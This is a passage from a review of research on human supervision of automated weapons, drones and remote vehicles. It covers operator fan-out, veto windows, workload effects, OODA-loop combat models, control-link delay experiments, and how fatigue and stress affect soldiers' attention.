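The veto calculation has no sharp limit between success and failure, unlike the delay margin of a steering loop. It also assumes that the operator turns to the alert immediately. In the queue example, the unstressed operator is free to do so for only one alert in three. If that operator had to finish earlier alerts first, the chance of a timely veto would fall from 92 percent to about 33 percent. A console that let an urgent alert interrupt other work would avoid much of this loss. The formula also assumes that the operator makes the right decision,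 so 92 percent is the chance that an operator who is certain to object does so in time.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can control at the same time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed a simple formula for it:

fan-out = activity time/interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot does useful work after a command, and interaction time is how long the person needs to attend to the robot. Fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time, so a robot that works for 60 seconds after 20 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of 3.

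They tested the formula on simulated robots searching a maze. Some early volunteers took their pay without trying very hard, so the researchers switched to eight-person races with cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, far more than they could use, and fan-out was the average number moving. Fan-out was 1.5 with the simplest robots, which stopped at any obstacle. It was 5.1 with robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles, and rose to 9.1 in a less cluttered maze.

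When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, however, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so a person could not keep even one robot moving all the time. A faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner and needs attention more often. The same should hold for fast weapons that need frequent human decisions, although the robots in the maze never crashed or came under fire.

Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, since most of it is spent thinking, so they estimated it by dividing activity time by measured fan-out. They then checked whether the estimate stayed the same for different robots with the same controls. It did in the first two races, but not on a smaller screen that required scrolling, because users of the simplest robots spent nearly all their effort entering commands. The formula is therefore better for comparing designs than for setting the number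 of drones per operator.

It also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a similar formula, in which neglect time is how long a vehicle can manage alone, and add waiting time to the bottom:

fan-out = neglect time/(interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a drone can operate alone for 240 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of attention, the formula that ignores waiting gives a fan-out of 7. An average wait of 40 seconds reduces it to 4. Some of the waiting is queueing, when two drones need help at once. The rest comes from lost situation awareness, when the operator has not noticed that a drone needs help.

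Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by asking 12 people to supervise four simulated armed drones attacking enemy air defences. Nine were serving officers or officer trainees, and none had flown drones operationally. Each person used one of four levels of automation in two sessions, an easier one with seven changes of plan and a harder one with 13. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, but the operator still had to adjust routes and plans.

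Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 72 percent of all waiting in the harder sessions. Including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36 percent at the highest level of automation and by up to 67 percent at lower levels.

The group whose computer recommended schedule changes had particular trouble, because the recommendations gave them another task. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, overlooked drones that needed attention and then faced long queues.

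The average lapse of 264 seconds is almost nine times the 30-second veto window, but the comparison is limited because the average covers all four levels of automation and typical lapses involved forgetting to fire or letting a drone fly into danger. The experiment measured waiting and did not test how often people stopped a wrong attack in time. With only three people at each level, the differences between levels are uncertain. The evidence better supports the general point that a supervisor who is free to act can still fail to notice that a decision is due.

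### When workload changes the operator's speed

The queue example kept the operator's speed fixed, but people may speed up or slow down with the amount of work. Many models assume that performance follows an upside-down U, peaking at moderate workload. The usual citation is the Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908, which rests on experiments in which mice learned to avoid electric shocks. The law concerns arousal, and applying it to the workload of drone operators is a considerable extrapolation.

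Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, put this idea into a queue. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of such models, credits them with the first study of how to schedule tasks for a server whose efficiency depends on recent work. The operator's state, x, is a running measure of how busy they have recently been, from 0 to 1:

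x′ = (b − x)/T

Here b is 1 while the operator works and 0 while they rest, and T sets how quickly the effect of past work fades. The time a task takes depends on x when the task starts. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, this relation was U-shaped, with tasks taking longest when people had been either very idle or very busy.

As an invented example of why this matters, suppose each alert takes 40 + 200(x − 0.6)² seconds and T is much longer than the time one alert takes.

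| Recent share of time busy | Time per alert | Alerts handled per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 s | 0.90 |
| 75% | 44.5 s | 1.01 |
| 90% | 58 s | 0.93 |
| 100% | 72 s | 0.83 |

An operator who rests a quarter of the time handles more alerts than one who never stops. When one alert arrives each minute, the operator can settle into a steady pace, spending 42 seconds on each alert and staying busy 70 percent of the time. But if a long surge keeps them working without a break, each alert eventually takes 72 seconds. They then fall behind even at the normal rate, and the backlog keeps growing after the surge ends.

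Savla and Frazzoli propose holding back the next task until x falls below a threshold, here about 75 percent. They prove that no other rule for releasing tasks can keep up with a higher arrival rate. The proof assumes that tasks are identical, arrive at regular intervals and are never dropped. The rule makes an alert wait while the operator rests, which might suit a long surveillance shift but could use up the whole veto window in a missile attack.

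The data support the overloaded side of the curve best. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The unstressed operator in the first queue example is already close to that level at 67 percent. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, found that busier operators left unmanned vehicles waiting longer. When they added this relation to a computer simulation, the simulation reproduced their data more accurately and made better predictions for other combinations of vehicles. Neither result shows that an idle operator performs worse, although Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom can reduce situation awareness.

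### Decision cycles in combat

The OODA loop is a repeating cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, developed the idea, and his followers hold that the side that moves through the cycle ahead of its enemy gains an advantage. *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (2022) assigns a time to each step and describes short cycles inside longer ones. For example, a close-range gun aims and fires many times while headquarters completes one cycle.

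Researchers in Australia have tried to calculate what being ahead is worth in a battle. They begin with equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916:

B′ = −r·R

R′ = −b·B

B and R are the sizes of the Blue and Red forces, and b and r are their lethalities, the rates at which each unit destroys enemy units. Because bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the fight, numbers count more than lethality. If both sides are equally lethal and 1,000 Blue units fight 600 Red ones, Blue wins with 800 left. If Blue is only half as lethal as Red, it still wins but has about 530 left.

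Lanchester's equations hide all decision-making inside the two lethalities. Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, bring it out by adding equations from the Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, who studied how connected oscillators fall into step. Each decision-maker becomes an oscillator that goes around the OODA cycle:

θ_i′ = ω_i − Σ σ_ij·sin(θ_i − θ_j − Φ_ij)

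The sum covers everyone to whom decision-maker i has a link, whether comrade or enemy.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | A decision-maker's position in the OODA cycle, as an angle |
| ω | The speed at which that person would go around the cycle alone |
| σ | Coupling, or how strongly one person responds to another |
| Φ | How far ahead of the other a person tries to stay (zero between comrades) |
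| O | How closely the members of a force keep in step, from 0 to 1 |
| Δ | Blue's average lead over Red, as an angle |
| κ | The physical lethality of Blue's weapons |

The two sets of equations meet in a formula for Blue's lethality:

b = κ·O·(1 + sin Δ)/2

Red's formula is the same with the sign of Δ reversed. If both forces keep perfectly in step and neither leads, each has half its physical lethality. If Blue leads by 30 degrees, or one minute in a 12-minute cycle, Blue has 75 percent and Red has 25 percent, a ratio of three to one. By Lanchester's rule, Red would then need about 1.7 times as many equally armed units to fight Blue to a draw. The advantage peaks at a lead of 90 degrees and disappears at 180.

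The model has no term for a delay in seconds, such as one caused by a slow radio link, so everyone responds to the others' present positions. A slow force instead has a lower ω or falls behind in angle, which reduces its lethality. Weak coupling inside a force lets its members drift apart, which reduces O. Since the formula multiplies these effects, a force that is both late and badly coordinated loses heavily. If coupling between the enemies is too weak to overcome their difference in speed, the faster side repeatedly laps the slower one, and the advantage passes back and forth.

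In the first scenario, two equal forces, each with 21 decision-makers, fight each other. Blue is a strict hierarchy with tight coupling, and Red is a looser network with many more links. Red wins across a wider range of strategies, which Ahern and colleagues attribute to its better connections.

They then let losses weaken each side's ability to track the other's decisions, and Red's advantage grew. In one pair of runs with the same strategies, Blue won when losses did not affect decisions. When they did, Blue led for most of the battle but was eventually wiped out. But when losses made each side concentrate harder on its enemy, the contest became nearly even, with many stalemates. In one of these runs, Red watched Blue so closely that Red's own members stopped acting in sync, and its lethality collapsed.

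More internal coupling does not always help either. In another scenario, a Blue force spread across 50 locations faces a Red force of the same total size concentrated at five. Moderate coupling helps Blue bring up its reserves, and it can win with slightly less lethal weapons. With very tight coupling, Blue's members attend to each other and respond too slowly to Red. A side with a large enough advantage in lethality still wins, however the forces are organised. Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, find a different drawback to pursuing speed. When Blue tries to stay too far ahead of Red, a third group representing the wider society can get ahead of Blue.

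Ahern and colleagues' equations count only the two forces' losses and do not represent attacks on airliners or friendly aircraft. Within a lead of 90 degrees, a faster decision always makes a force more effective. The extra seconds an operator spends checking a target therefore appear only as a disadvantage.

How much speed matters in a model also depends on a formula the modellers chose. In *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties* (2022), McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues combine decision cycles with equations from ecology and find that faster decisions can let Blue survive even when it is otherwise less effective than Red. In their basic model, a force with the worst possible timing keeps half the strength it has when the sides are level in timing, whereas in Ahern and colleagues' model it keeps none.

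No battle data show which of the two is right. Other researchers have fitted Lanchester's equations to past battles, including Kursk and the Ardennes, but their lethality figures include the effects of decision-making instead of measuring them separately. Zuparic and colleagues cite efforts to measure decision cycles in military headquarters, which could supply some of the missing numbers. Ahern and colleagues invented all their networks, speeds and couplings for illustration. McLennan-Smith and colleagues write that validating all such models, including their own, "is a challenge".

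## Experiments on delay in remote control and takeover

Models of whole battles are hard to check, but experimenters can use a flight simulator to measure how delay affects the operator. The results differ widely. In one test, a delay of a tenth of a second cut a missile's kill rate from 73 percent to zero. In another, a delay of a quarter of a second had no clear effect on people searching a route for targets. Interpreting either result requires knowing how fast things were moving, what the experimenters counted as success, and where in the chain they put the delay.

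### Taking over from an autopilot

A takeover is the transfer of control from a machine to a person during operation. Eraslan and colleagues proposed timing takeovers by capacity for maneuver, the control range left before an actuator reaches its limit. They tested this on 15 people who used a desktop screen and a gaming joystick. The participants had an average age of 23 and included university students and an airline pilot with 2,600 flight hours.

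The screen showed an orange circle that moved up and down and a blue ball that stood for the aircraft's nose. For the first 50 seconds an autopilot kept the ball near the circle. Then the simulated aircraft suddenly began to respond differently. When an alert sounded, the participant pressed a button, took the joystick and steered for the rest of the three-minute run. Everyone had practised in three 90-second runs.

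The change added a delay of 0.2 seconds, but it also did something else, which is visible in the equations for the aircraft before and after:

before: 1/(s(s+10))

after: e^(−0.2s)/(s(s+5)(s+10))

Here s is the engineers' symbol for a rate of change, and e^(−0.2s) is the delay. The new factor 1/(s+5) makes the aircraft respond more gradually, adding roughly another 0.2 seconds of lag. It also cuts the response to a slow, steady command to one fifth, much as an effectiveness λ of 0.2 would. Participants therefore had to cope with controls that were both late and weak, and the results cannot show how much harm each problem did.

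Each participant flew with three different alert times. The table gives averages, with standard errors in brackets.

| When the alert sounded | Tracking error | Rise in error after the change | Reaction time | From change to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (autopilot alone) | 478 | – | – | – |
| 5.5 s after the change | 383 (16) | 216 (4.3) | 1.07 s | 6.64 s |
| Immediately | 354 (15) | 82 (1.4) | 0.98 s | 0.98 s |
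| 1.1 s after, based on remaining control range | 348 (14) | 26 (0.7) | 0.99 s | 2.12 s |

Tracking error is the typical distance between ball and circle from the change to the end of the run. Its units are specific to the simulation, so only relative differences matter. The alert based on remaining control range gave the smallest error, 27 percent below the autopilot's. Its advantage over the immediate alert was only 6 percentage points, well within the standard errors, and Eraslan and colleagues do not treat it as significant.

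Even with the late alert, the error was 20 percent lower than the autopilot's. This is partly because the error is averaged over 130 seconds, so a few bad seconds at the start have little effect. The autopilot was also a weak comparison, since its settings were fixed and suited the aircraft as it was before the change. The result is therefore little evidence of how people would compare with an autopilot that could adjust.

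The third column is the researchers' measure of how smoothly control passed from machine to person. They subtracted the error in the ten seconds before the change from the error in the ten seconds after it. With the late alert, the autopilot was still flying for more than six of those ten seconds, so the score of 216 mostly reflects the failing autopilot rather than a clumsy handover.

The gap between 82 and 26 is harder to explain. People who took over about two seconds after the change had a smoother transfer than those who took over after about one. Eraslan and colleagues suggest that a pilot may not need to act at once, but they do not identify a cause. The finding comes from one kind of failure and a difference of about a second, so it would only weakly support telling weapon operators to wait.

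The researchers calculated when a model pilot watching the remaining control range would notice the trouble, and played a sound to the participants at that moment. The participants did not watch the range themselves, so the experiment tested their response to a well-timed alarm. A person watching a gauge might do worse, partly because the gauge can be misleading. For example, the autopilot flying alone kept more control range in reserve than any human did, because it was failing to use its actuators effectively.

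The researchers also ran the three alert times with a simulated pilot, which gave errors of 363, 319 and 318. The human errors were 5 to 11 percent larger, and the alert times ranked in almost the same order. This result is encouraging for models of this kind, at least for a simple task with one axis of movement.

In a milder version of the failure, with 0.18 seconds of added delay, the advantage of the well-timed alert largely disappeared. Tracking errors were 259 with a late alert, 236 with an immediate one and 218 with one based on control range, compared with 408 for the autopilot alone. The smoothness scores, in the same order, were 196, 209 and 203, so the late alert did slightly better. Only three people took part, too few to tell whether any alert time was better.

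The reaction times of about one second are probably close to the fastest a supervisor could manage, because the participants knew an alert was coming, had one button to press and had no other work. A driver called back to the wheel also has to work out what the traffic is doing, which takes longer, and an operator asked to stop an attack has to decide whether the attack is wrong.

### Advising the autopilot

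In their second experiment, Eraslan and colleagues left the autopilot in control throughout. Ten of the earlier participants supervised a simulated F-16 fighter whose control surfaces failed twice in one flight, dropping first to 20 percent effectiveness and then to 15 percent. Training runs had also included a drop to 30 percent.

The autopilot did all the steering, and the participants used a lever on the joystick to give it a whole number from 1 to 20. A higher number made it keep the control surfaces further from their limits, but follow the commanded course less closely. A sound and a coloured line on the screen signalled each failure and its severity.

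The researchers compared these flights with three autopilots working alone. On a scale where 1 is the control range they wanted to keep in reserve, the flights with human advice averaged 1.16, and the unaided autopilots averaged between 0.81 and 0.92. The aircraft also followed its commanded altitude and speed more closely with human advice. Two of the unaided autopilots did not respond properly to the second failure.

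The comparison favours the human adviser. During training, the experimenters told participants the best number for each single failure but left them to judge how to combine two. One autopilot in the comparison used the same kind of number, but it was fixed at 50, far outside the range open to participants. A fairer comparison would have included an autopilot that set its number according to the severity of the failure. The software already had enough information about severity to colour the line.

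Results improved further when the autopilot also received an estimate of how much effectiveness remained, even when the estimate was off by 0.2, which was at least as large as the true value. Eraslan and colleagues attribute this estimate to a "situation aware" pilot, but the software supplied it automatically. The experiment therefore shows that the information is useful, but not that a person could provide it.

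In theory, this kind of advice should tolerate delay better than steering does, because the autopilot makes the rapid corrections. The experiment did not test this, since it had no communication delay between the adviser and the aircraft.

### Flying a fighter with late controls

Thirtyacre (2022), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, studied the effect of delay (latency) in command and control (C2) on pilots who steered continuously while an opponent tried to shoot them. The 29 participants were fighter pilots with recent flying experience, all qualified to lead a formation. Each fought 12 simulated duels in a virtual-reality headset, for a total of 348.

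Half of the duels began with the aircraft 3.5 nautical miles apart, flying straight at each other at 450 knots. The others began side by side at 250 knots. Every pilot flew each type of duel once with no added delay and once with each added delay of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25 seconds. The pilots did not know which delay they had, and Thirtyacre balanced the order so that practice would not favour any one setting.

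The software recorded the angles between the two aircraft three times near the end of each duel and turned them into a score. A pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it scored 1, and a pilot in the opposite position scored −1. Because the duels included no weapons effects, the score measures who held the better position, not the kill rate.

A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference in either kind of duel, and many pilots did not notice it. Longer delays lowered the average score. In the slow duels it fell steadily, to 0.351 below the undelayed score at one second and 0.470 below at 1.25 seconds. In the fast duels it levelled off between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds and was 0.197 below the undelayed score at one second, then dropped to 0.406 below at 1.25 seconds.

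Thirtyacre attributes the plateau to the long, steady turn a pilot can hold in a fast duel. Delay matters little while the controls stay still, and becomes noticeable only when the pilot tightens or loosens the turn. In a slow duel the pilot has to keep rolling the aircraft to new angles, and each movement arrives late.

The recordings also show that at short delays, pilots rolled past the angle they wanted or stopped short of it. At 0.75 seconds and above, the throttle and air brakes lagged enough to cause large swings in speed, which left the aircraft turning too wide or without the energy to finish a manoeuvre. Delay in the machine also took pilots' attention away from the fight, because they became absorbed in getting one action to work and looked at the wider situation only occasionally.

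In preliminary tests with link delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground. If a pilot's own lag is 0.25 seconds, a link delay of 1.5 seconds brings the total to 1.75 seconds. In the crossover model described earlier, the pilot could then correct errors at a crossover frequency of no more than 0.9 radians per second, less than a quarter of the value in the earlier example. With a link delay of 1.25 seconds, the limit is 1.05 radians per second, so the model does not predict a sudden break between the two delays. Pilots in a hard turning fight may have been unwilling or unable to steer as gently as these limits require.

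Even with a 1.25-second delay, pilots on average ended in a better position than their opponent, but their simulated aircraft was superior. They pulled turns of up to 11 g, while the opponent never exceeded 7.3 g. Thirtyacre estimates that evenly matched sides would score near zero without delay, and that a 1.25-second delay would lower a pilot's score to about −0.4, probably resulting in a loss.

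Thirtyacre judges delays up to 0.25 seconds acceptable and delays above 1.25 seconds unacceptable for manual flying. The 1.25-second limit is easier to accept than the 0.25-second one. The old US flying-qualities specification allowed a delay of 0.25 seconds only at its worst grade. That specification relied on pilots' ratings, while Thirtyacre scored the aircraft's position. A good pilot can hold position for two minutes despite the delay by working harder. Finding no significant difference among 29 people also does not prove that there was none.

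Satellite control would rarely meet the lower limit. Thirtyacre gives typical delays of 0.25 to 1 second in each direction, so the time from moving the stick to seeing the result would be 0.5 to 2 seconds. The experiment covers roughly the lower half of that range.

Thirtyacre also concludes that a slow link and slow human decisions compound each other. This is plausible, and the veto-time calculation in the last section gave a similar result for operators who start with time to spare. But the experiment varied only the link delay. Measuring the combined effect would require slowing the pilots as well, for example by testing them both rested and exhausted at each delay.

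### The missile that missed in the simulator

In *A Demonstration of Delay and Constructive Modeling Effects in Distributed Interactive Simulation*, Doyal, Penry and colleagues (1998) connected a simulator for an air-defence missile battery to an F-16 cockpit simulator. Eight current or former military pilots each flew 16 routes on which an unexpected missile site appeared and fired once. The pilots could turn away and release chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. A human operator launched the missile in half of the trials, and a computer program launched it in the other half.

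With no added delay between the simulators, the missile killed the aircraft in 38 of 52 usable trials, or 73 percent. With 100 milliseconds of added delay, the most the technical standard for such exercises allowed, it killed the aircraft in none of 53. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a tenth of a second defeats a real missile. The result came from the way the two computers exchanged positions:

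1. The aircraft simulator sent out its position, and the message arrived late.
2. The missile simulator ignored the time stamp and treated the old position as the current one. The missile flew to where the aircraft had been and exploded there.
3. The message about the explosion also took time to reach the aircraft simulator, while the aircraft flew on.
4. The aircraft simulator compared the point of the explosion with its own latest position, and counted a kill if the two were within 35 metres.

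At the planned speed of 480 knots, the aircraft covered about 25 metres in a tenth of a second. If both messages were late by that much, the extra distance would be about 49 metres, which would explain most of the 56-metre increase in the measured miss distance, from 30 metres to 86. The effect on kills also depended on the choice of a 35-metre kill radius. The average miss was just inside that radius without the delay and far outside it with the delay. If the researchers had assumed a radius of 150 metres, they might have seen almost no effect on kills.

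Step 3 has no equivalent in a real attack, because a warhead damages an aircraft without first sending it a message. Step 2 does, because a weapon that receives its target's position over a data link will aim at the wrong place if its software treats old data as current. The software can correct most of the error by reading the time stamp and assuming that the target kept its course. Even a fighter in a 5 g turn departs from a straight path by only about a quarter of a metre in a tenth of a second. Doyal and colleagues, who set out to expose this flaw, write that accurate clocks and time stamps could make the error insignificant.

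The human operator fired later than the program, when the aircraft was closer, but did not achieve a significantly higher kill rate. The operator controlled little beyond the timing of a single shot, so the result is poor evidence that human and automatic launches are equivalent.

The simulator flaw could also distort tests of human control, because armed forces use connected simulators to judge weapons and crews, and the computers can record the same events differently. One of the researchers had watched an exercise in which Patriot air-defence missiles were launched at incoming ballistic missiles. The operators on the ballistic-missile side did not see the Patriot launch until well after their own missiles had hit. A measurement of whether an operator intervened in time would have depended on which computer it came from.

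### Searching for targets and identifying friends

At the other extreme, *Human-Robot Interaction In The Context Of Simulated Route Reconnaissance Missions* (Chen, Durlach and colleagues, 2008) found that a delay of 250 milliseconds did not significantly change how well robot operators detected targets, although degrading the link did affect how usable they thought the system was. Participants searched routes for targets using a ground robot that they drove by remote control, a ground robot and a drone that were partly autonomous, or all three together.

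This is consistent with the results from faster tasks. A late steering command may send a robot slightly off the road, but a roadside target remains visible for much longer than a quarter of a second. The number of targets found can therefore fail to reflect a loss of steering accuracy. The usability ratings suggest that participants noticed a problem.

*CARE*, a robotics paper by Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), reports a similar gap between the final result and the quality of control. Their robot helps a person carry a load and has to leave the person's path when it meets an obstacle that only the person can cross. In computer tests, the researchers made a simulated operator react 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds late to the robot's movements. The share of missions completed changed less than the share in which the robot lost track of the operator or stalled. Because the operator was simulated, the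 test is better evidence of how the controller handles a slow partner than of how people behave. The result is still a reason to distrust experiments that count only completed missions.

Delay can also affect what the operator knows. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) asked people to play infantry soldiers in a simulation and shoot only enemies. In the first experiment, 24 people shot fewer friends and more enemies with a blue-force tracking display, which shows the positions of friendly troops, than with no aid. A rifle-mounted device that signalled whether the target was friendly worked about as well.

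In the second experiment, another 24 participants used the tracking display with and without a 10-second delay in the positions it showed. The delay did not significantly reduce the number of enemies they hit, but it significantly increased how often they shot at friends. Telling them about the delay did not prevent this.

The likely reason is that people took an empty spot on the display as a sign that a figure was not a friend. With a 10-second delay, a soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second is 15 metres from the position shown. Even a participant who knows this doesn't know which way the soldier went. Bryant and Smith found a strong tendency to fire in both delayed conditions. Everyone in this experiment had a tracking display, so the results cannot show whether a late display is worse than none.

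A 10-second delay was not extreme for equipment of that period. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2017) reports that the US Army's tracking system could lag by up to five minutes, and that its successor cut this to 10 seconds or less. In *Blue Force Tracking system's next gen comes closer to real time* (2008), an official responsible for the aviation version told Defense One that the lag for aircraft did not meet the stated requirement. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers 600 metres in 10 seconds.

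An experiment that recorded only hits on enemies would have made the late display look harmless. The same could happen in a trial of an autonomous weapon, where a supervisor with old information might approve every correct attack but fail to stop the wrong ones.

### Speed, practice and prediction

Comparing how far things move during the delay with how accurate the operator has to be resolves much of the disagreement between these results. In the missile test, the two late messages together put the explosion about 49 metres further from the aircraft, and the warhead's assumed reach was only 35 metres. The friendly soldiers probably moved further in 10 seconds than the distance between one figure and another. A person looking for a roadside target needs much less precision, and a quarter-second delay makes little difference.

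However, the harm from delay depends on how quickly the operator has to change the command, so speed alone is not enough to predict it. In Thirtyacre's experiment, most delays did less harm in the faster duels because the controls needed fewer changes. A drone crossing open country at 200 kilometres per hour may need only an occasional correction, while a slow one flying through a doorway needs many.

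One of Thirtyacre's pilots averaged a score of 0.668 with 1.25 seconds of delay, which suggests that technique can make up for much of the delay. The pilots had spent their careers in aircraft with no link delay and had about two minutes to get used to each setting, so experienced remote operators might do better.

NC State's *Sensitivity to Time Improves Performance at Remotely Controlling Devices* (2017) describes an experiment by Federico Scholcover and Douglas Gillan in which 22 people drove a remote-controlled car around a course with delays of 0.4 to 1 second. Those who were better at judging short intervals made 3.5 errors a minute, compared with 6.1 for the others. The better group was no faster overall but paused 0.2 seconds longer between commands. The researchers did not know whether people could learn this sense of timing. If people cannot learn it, an armed force might have to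 select operators who already have it.

Learning to wait for the right interval works only if the interval stays the same. Thirtyacre kept the delay constant within each duel, and Scholcover and Gillan did so within each run. Eraslan and colleagues added a delay during the flight, but it then stayed at 0.2 seconds. None of them tested a delay that kept changing, as it can on a jammed or crowded drone link. Their results probably understate the difficulty of steering over such a link, but they don't show by how much.

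Engineers have several ways to help an operator cope with a slow link. Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011), in *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*, describe three for uncrewed ground vehicles:

- Software can smooth the joystick commands, limit how fast they change when the delay is long, and stop the vehicle if the commands no longer fit the video.
- A predictive display can show where the vehicle is now instead of where it was when the camera took the picture.
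- The operator can give the vehicle a goal and leave the steering to its own computer.

A predictive display takes the vehicle's last known position and adds the effect of every command already on its way. The operator steers the predicted vehicle, which responds at once. Thirtyacre recommends such a display and automatic airspeed control for remotely flown fighters, but did not test either. Limiting the commands causes the same loss of accuracy as any gentler steering.

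The prediction also requires an accurate estimate of the delay. If the software assumes half a second and the link takes a full second, a drone flying at 50 metres per second appears 25 metres from its true position. A wrong position shown as current may be worse than an old one that the operator knows is old.

Predicting the target's movement is harder than predicting one's own vehicle's, because the software does not know what the other side will do. For a target that turns at a steady rate, the error grows with the square of the delay. A fighter in a 5 g turn strays about a quarter of a metre from its predicted path in a tenth of a second, and about 25 metres in one second. Extrapolating a vehicle's movement also cannot show whether it has picked up a family since the last picture.

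Most of these experiments treated delay as a handicap, but a delay in the machine's own actions can give the person time to act. *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams* (Goodman, 2016) studied a game in which a person and a computer program both drew routes for spaceships. Goodman expected people to merely supervise a program that responded instantly, and to do the work themselves when the program was slow. The experiments and models showed that the program's delay significantly affected the team's performance and who did what. The game is very different from combat, but weapon designers also have to choose how long the machine waits. They can make an on-the-loop weapon fire sooner only by shortening the time the operator has to veto it.

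## Experiments on stress, time pressure and trust in machine advice

A longer veto window helps only if the operator is alert enough to use it and willing to disagree with the machine. Most experiments test only one of these conditions. Military researchers have tested the attention of cold, hungry soldiers who had barely slept, while psychologists have given rested volunteers bad advice from a machine and counted how often they followed it.

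### Soldiers on exhausting courses

*The fog of war* (Lieberman et al., 2005) describes two groups of American servicemen who took the same computer tests during training meant to resemble combat. One group was Army Ranger officers with an average of nine years' service. The other was trainees trying to qualify for the Navy SEALs, most of them enlisted men with about three years' service. Both groups became much worse at every ability tested, from simple reactions to memory and logical reasoning. According to the paper, the losses were greater than those alcohol intoxication typically produces.

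The Rangers' course lasted 53 hours. They hiked with heavy loads, travelled in small boats and had 1,250 kilocalories of food in total. The SEAL trainees took their tests after 73 hours of "Hell Week", during which they slept for one hour and endured severe cold. More than half of them dropped out, so the results for those who finished may understate the effect on an average trainee.

*Sustained Military Operations and Cognitive Performance* (Vrijkotte, Roelands and colleagues, 2016) reviewed field studies of this kind. Only seven of 589 publications met its criteria, which included at least 36 hours of operations with little or no sleep. The table shows results from five of the courses.

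| Course | Length | Total sleep | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger training | 53 hours | Not reported | Choice reactions 20% slower; errors up from 12.5 to 39.8; almost 25% fewer faint signals detected |
| SEAL Hell Week | 73 hours | 1 hour | Choice reactions 15% slower; errors up 700%; a learning task took twice as long |
| Simulated operation | 84 hours | About 7 hours | About 60% fewer faint signals detected; no significant change in reaction time |
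| Survival training | 7 days | Not reported | Simple reactions 5% slower; number of correct responses unchanged |
| Winter survival training | 9 days | Not reported | No significant change in vigilance |

In the choice test, a mark appears in one of four places and the soldier presses the matching key. In the vigilance test, a mark that is hard to see occasionally appears somewhere on the screen for two seconds. The vigilance test is closer to the work of watching a quiet radar console. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* cites a 37 percent fall in vigilance after 72 hours of SEAL training.

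Errors rose far more than reaction times. If the operator in the earlier 10-second veto example slowed by 20 percent, as the Rangers did, the share of timely vetoes would fall only from 92 to 85 percent. But an operator who makes three times as many mistakes may veto the wrong attack, or none at all, even with ample time to respond.

Vrijkotte and colleagues conclude that vigilance, reaction time and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) decline within a few hours and keep declining for up to about 80 hours. All three recover quickly with a little rest. Reasoning also suffers after short periods of high stress, but it takes longer to recover than such operations allow. A crew that feels alert again after a nap may therefore still reason poorly.

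The review found no significant loss of vigilance, reaction speed or working memory after more than 80 hours. This is weak evidence that soldiers get used to the strain, because the longer courses differed from the shorter ones, and on some of them the men probably slept more. Soldiers on one five-day course, for example, slept for an estimated five to seven hours, and those on the nine-day course may have had more than three hours of unbroken sleep.

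### Watching and deciding

Tired people do not get worse at every task. *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress* (Passi, Lukander and colleagues, 2022) studied 45 Finnish conscripts, comparing those who had slept normally with those who had marched about 30 kilometres through the night. Teams of three then cleared two mock urban buildings of enemies, using training pistols that fired marking rounds. The conscripts took two attention tests before and after the battle, and repeated one of them halfway through.

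In the first test, which lasted about ten minutes, conscripts had to react as fast as possible to a signal that appeared at rare, irregular intervals. Passi and colleagues compare this to monitoring a radar. Before the battle, the median reaction time was 300 milliseconds for the marchers and 269 for the rested group. The marchers had a median of 8.5 lapses of attention, compared with 1 for the rested group.

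In the second test, signals came steadily for about five minutes. Conscripts had to respond to most of them but hold back when a rare one appeared, much as a soldier must sometimes decide not to shoot. The marchers were as fast and accurate as the rested group. Passi and colleagues suggest that the livelier task kept the marchers alert. The test also displayed a message after each mistake, which may have encouraged them to try harder.

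A loss of 31 milliseconds hardly matters in a veto window of several seconds. The lapses are more worrying, because a supervisor whose attention has drifted may not notice that a decision is due, as often happened in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with simulated drones. The difference between the two tests also suggests that fatigue affects some kinds of supervision more than others. An operator who watches a weapon that nearly always acts correctly has long periods with nothing to do, without the regular prompts to stay awake that come with approving every shot.

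The mock battle had little effect on the scores. It raised heart rates by about nine beats a minute at the halfway test, but the conscripts made no more errors than before. By the final test they responded 38 milliseconds more slowly on the second task. They took these tests seated around a table, at least ten minutes after leaving a building, so the experiment measured how well they recovered from the fight rather than how well they thought during it.

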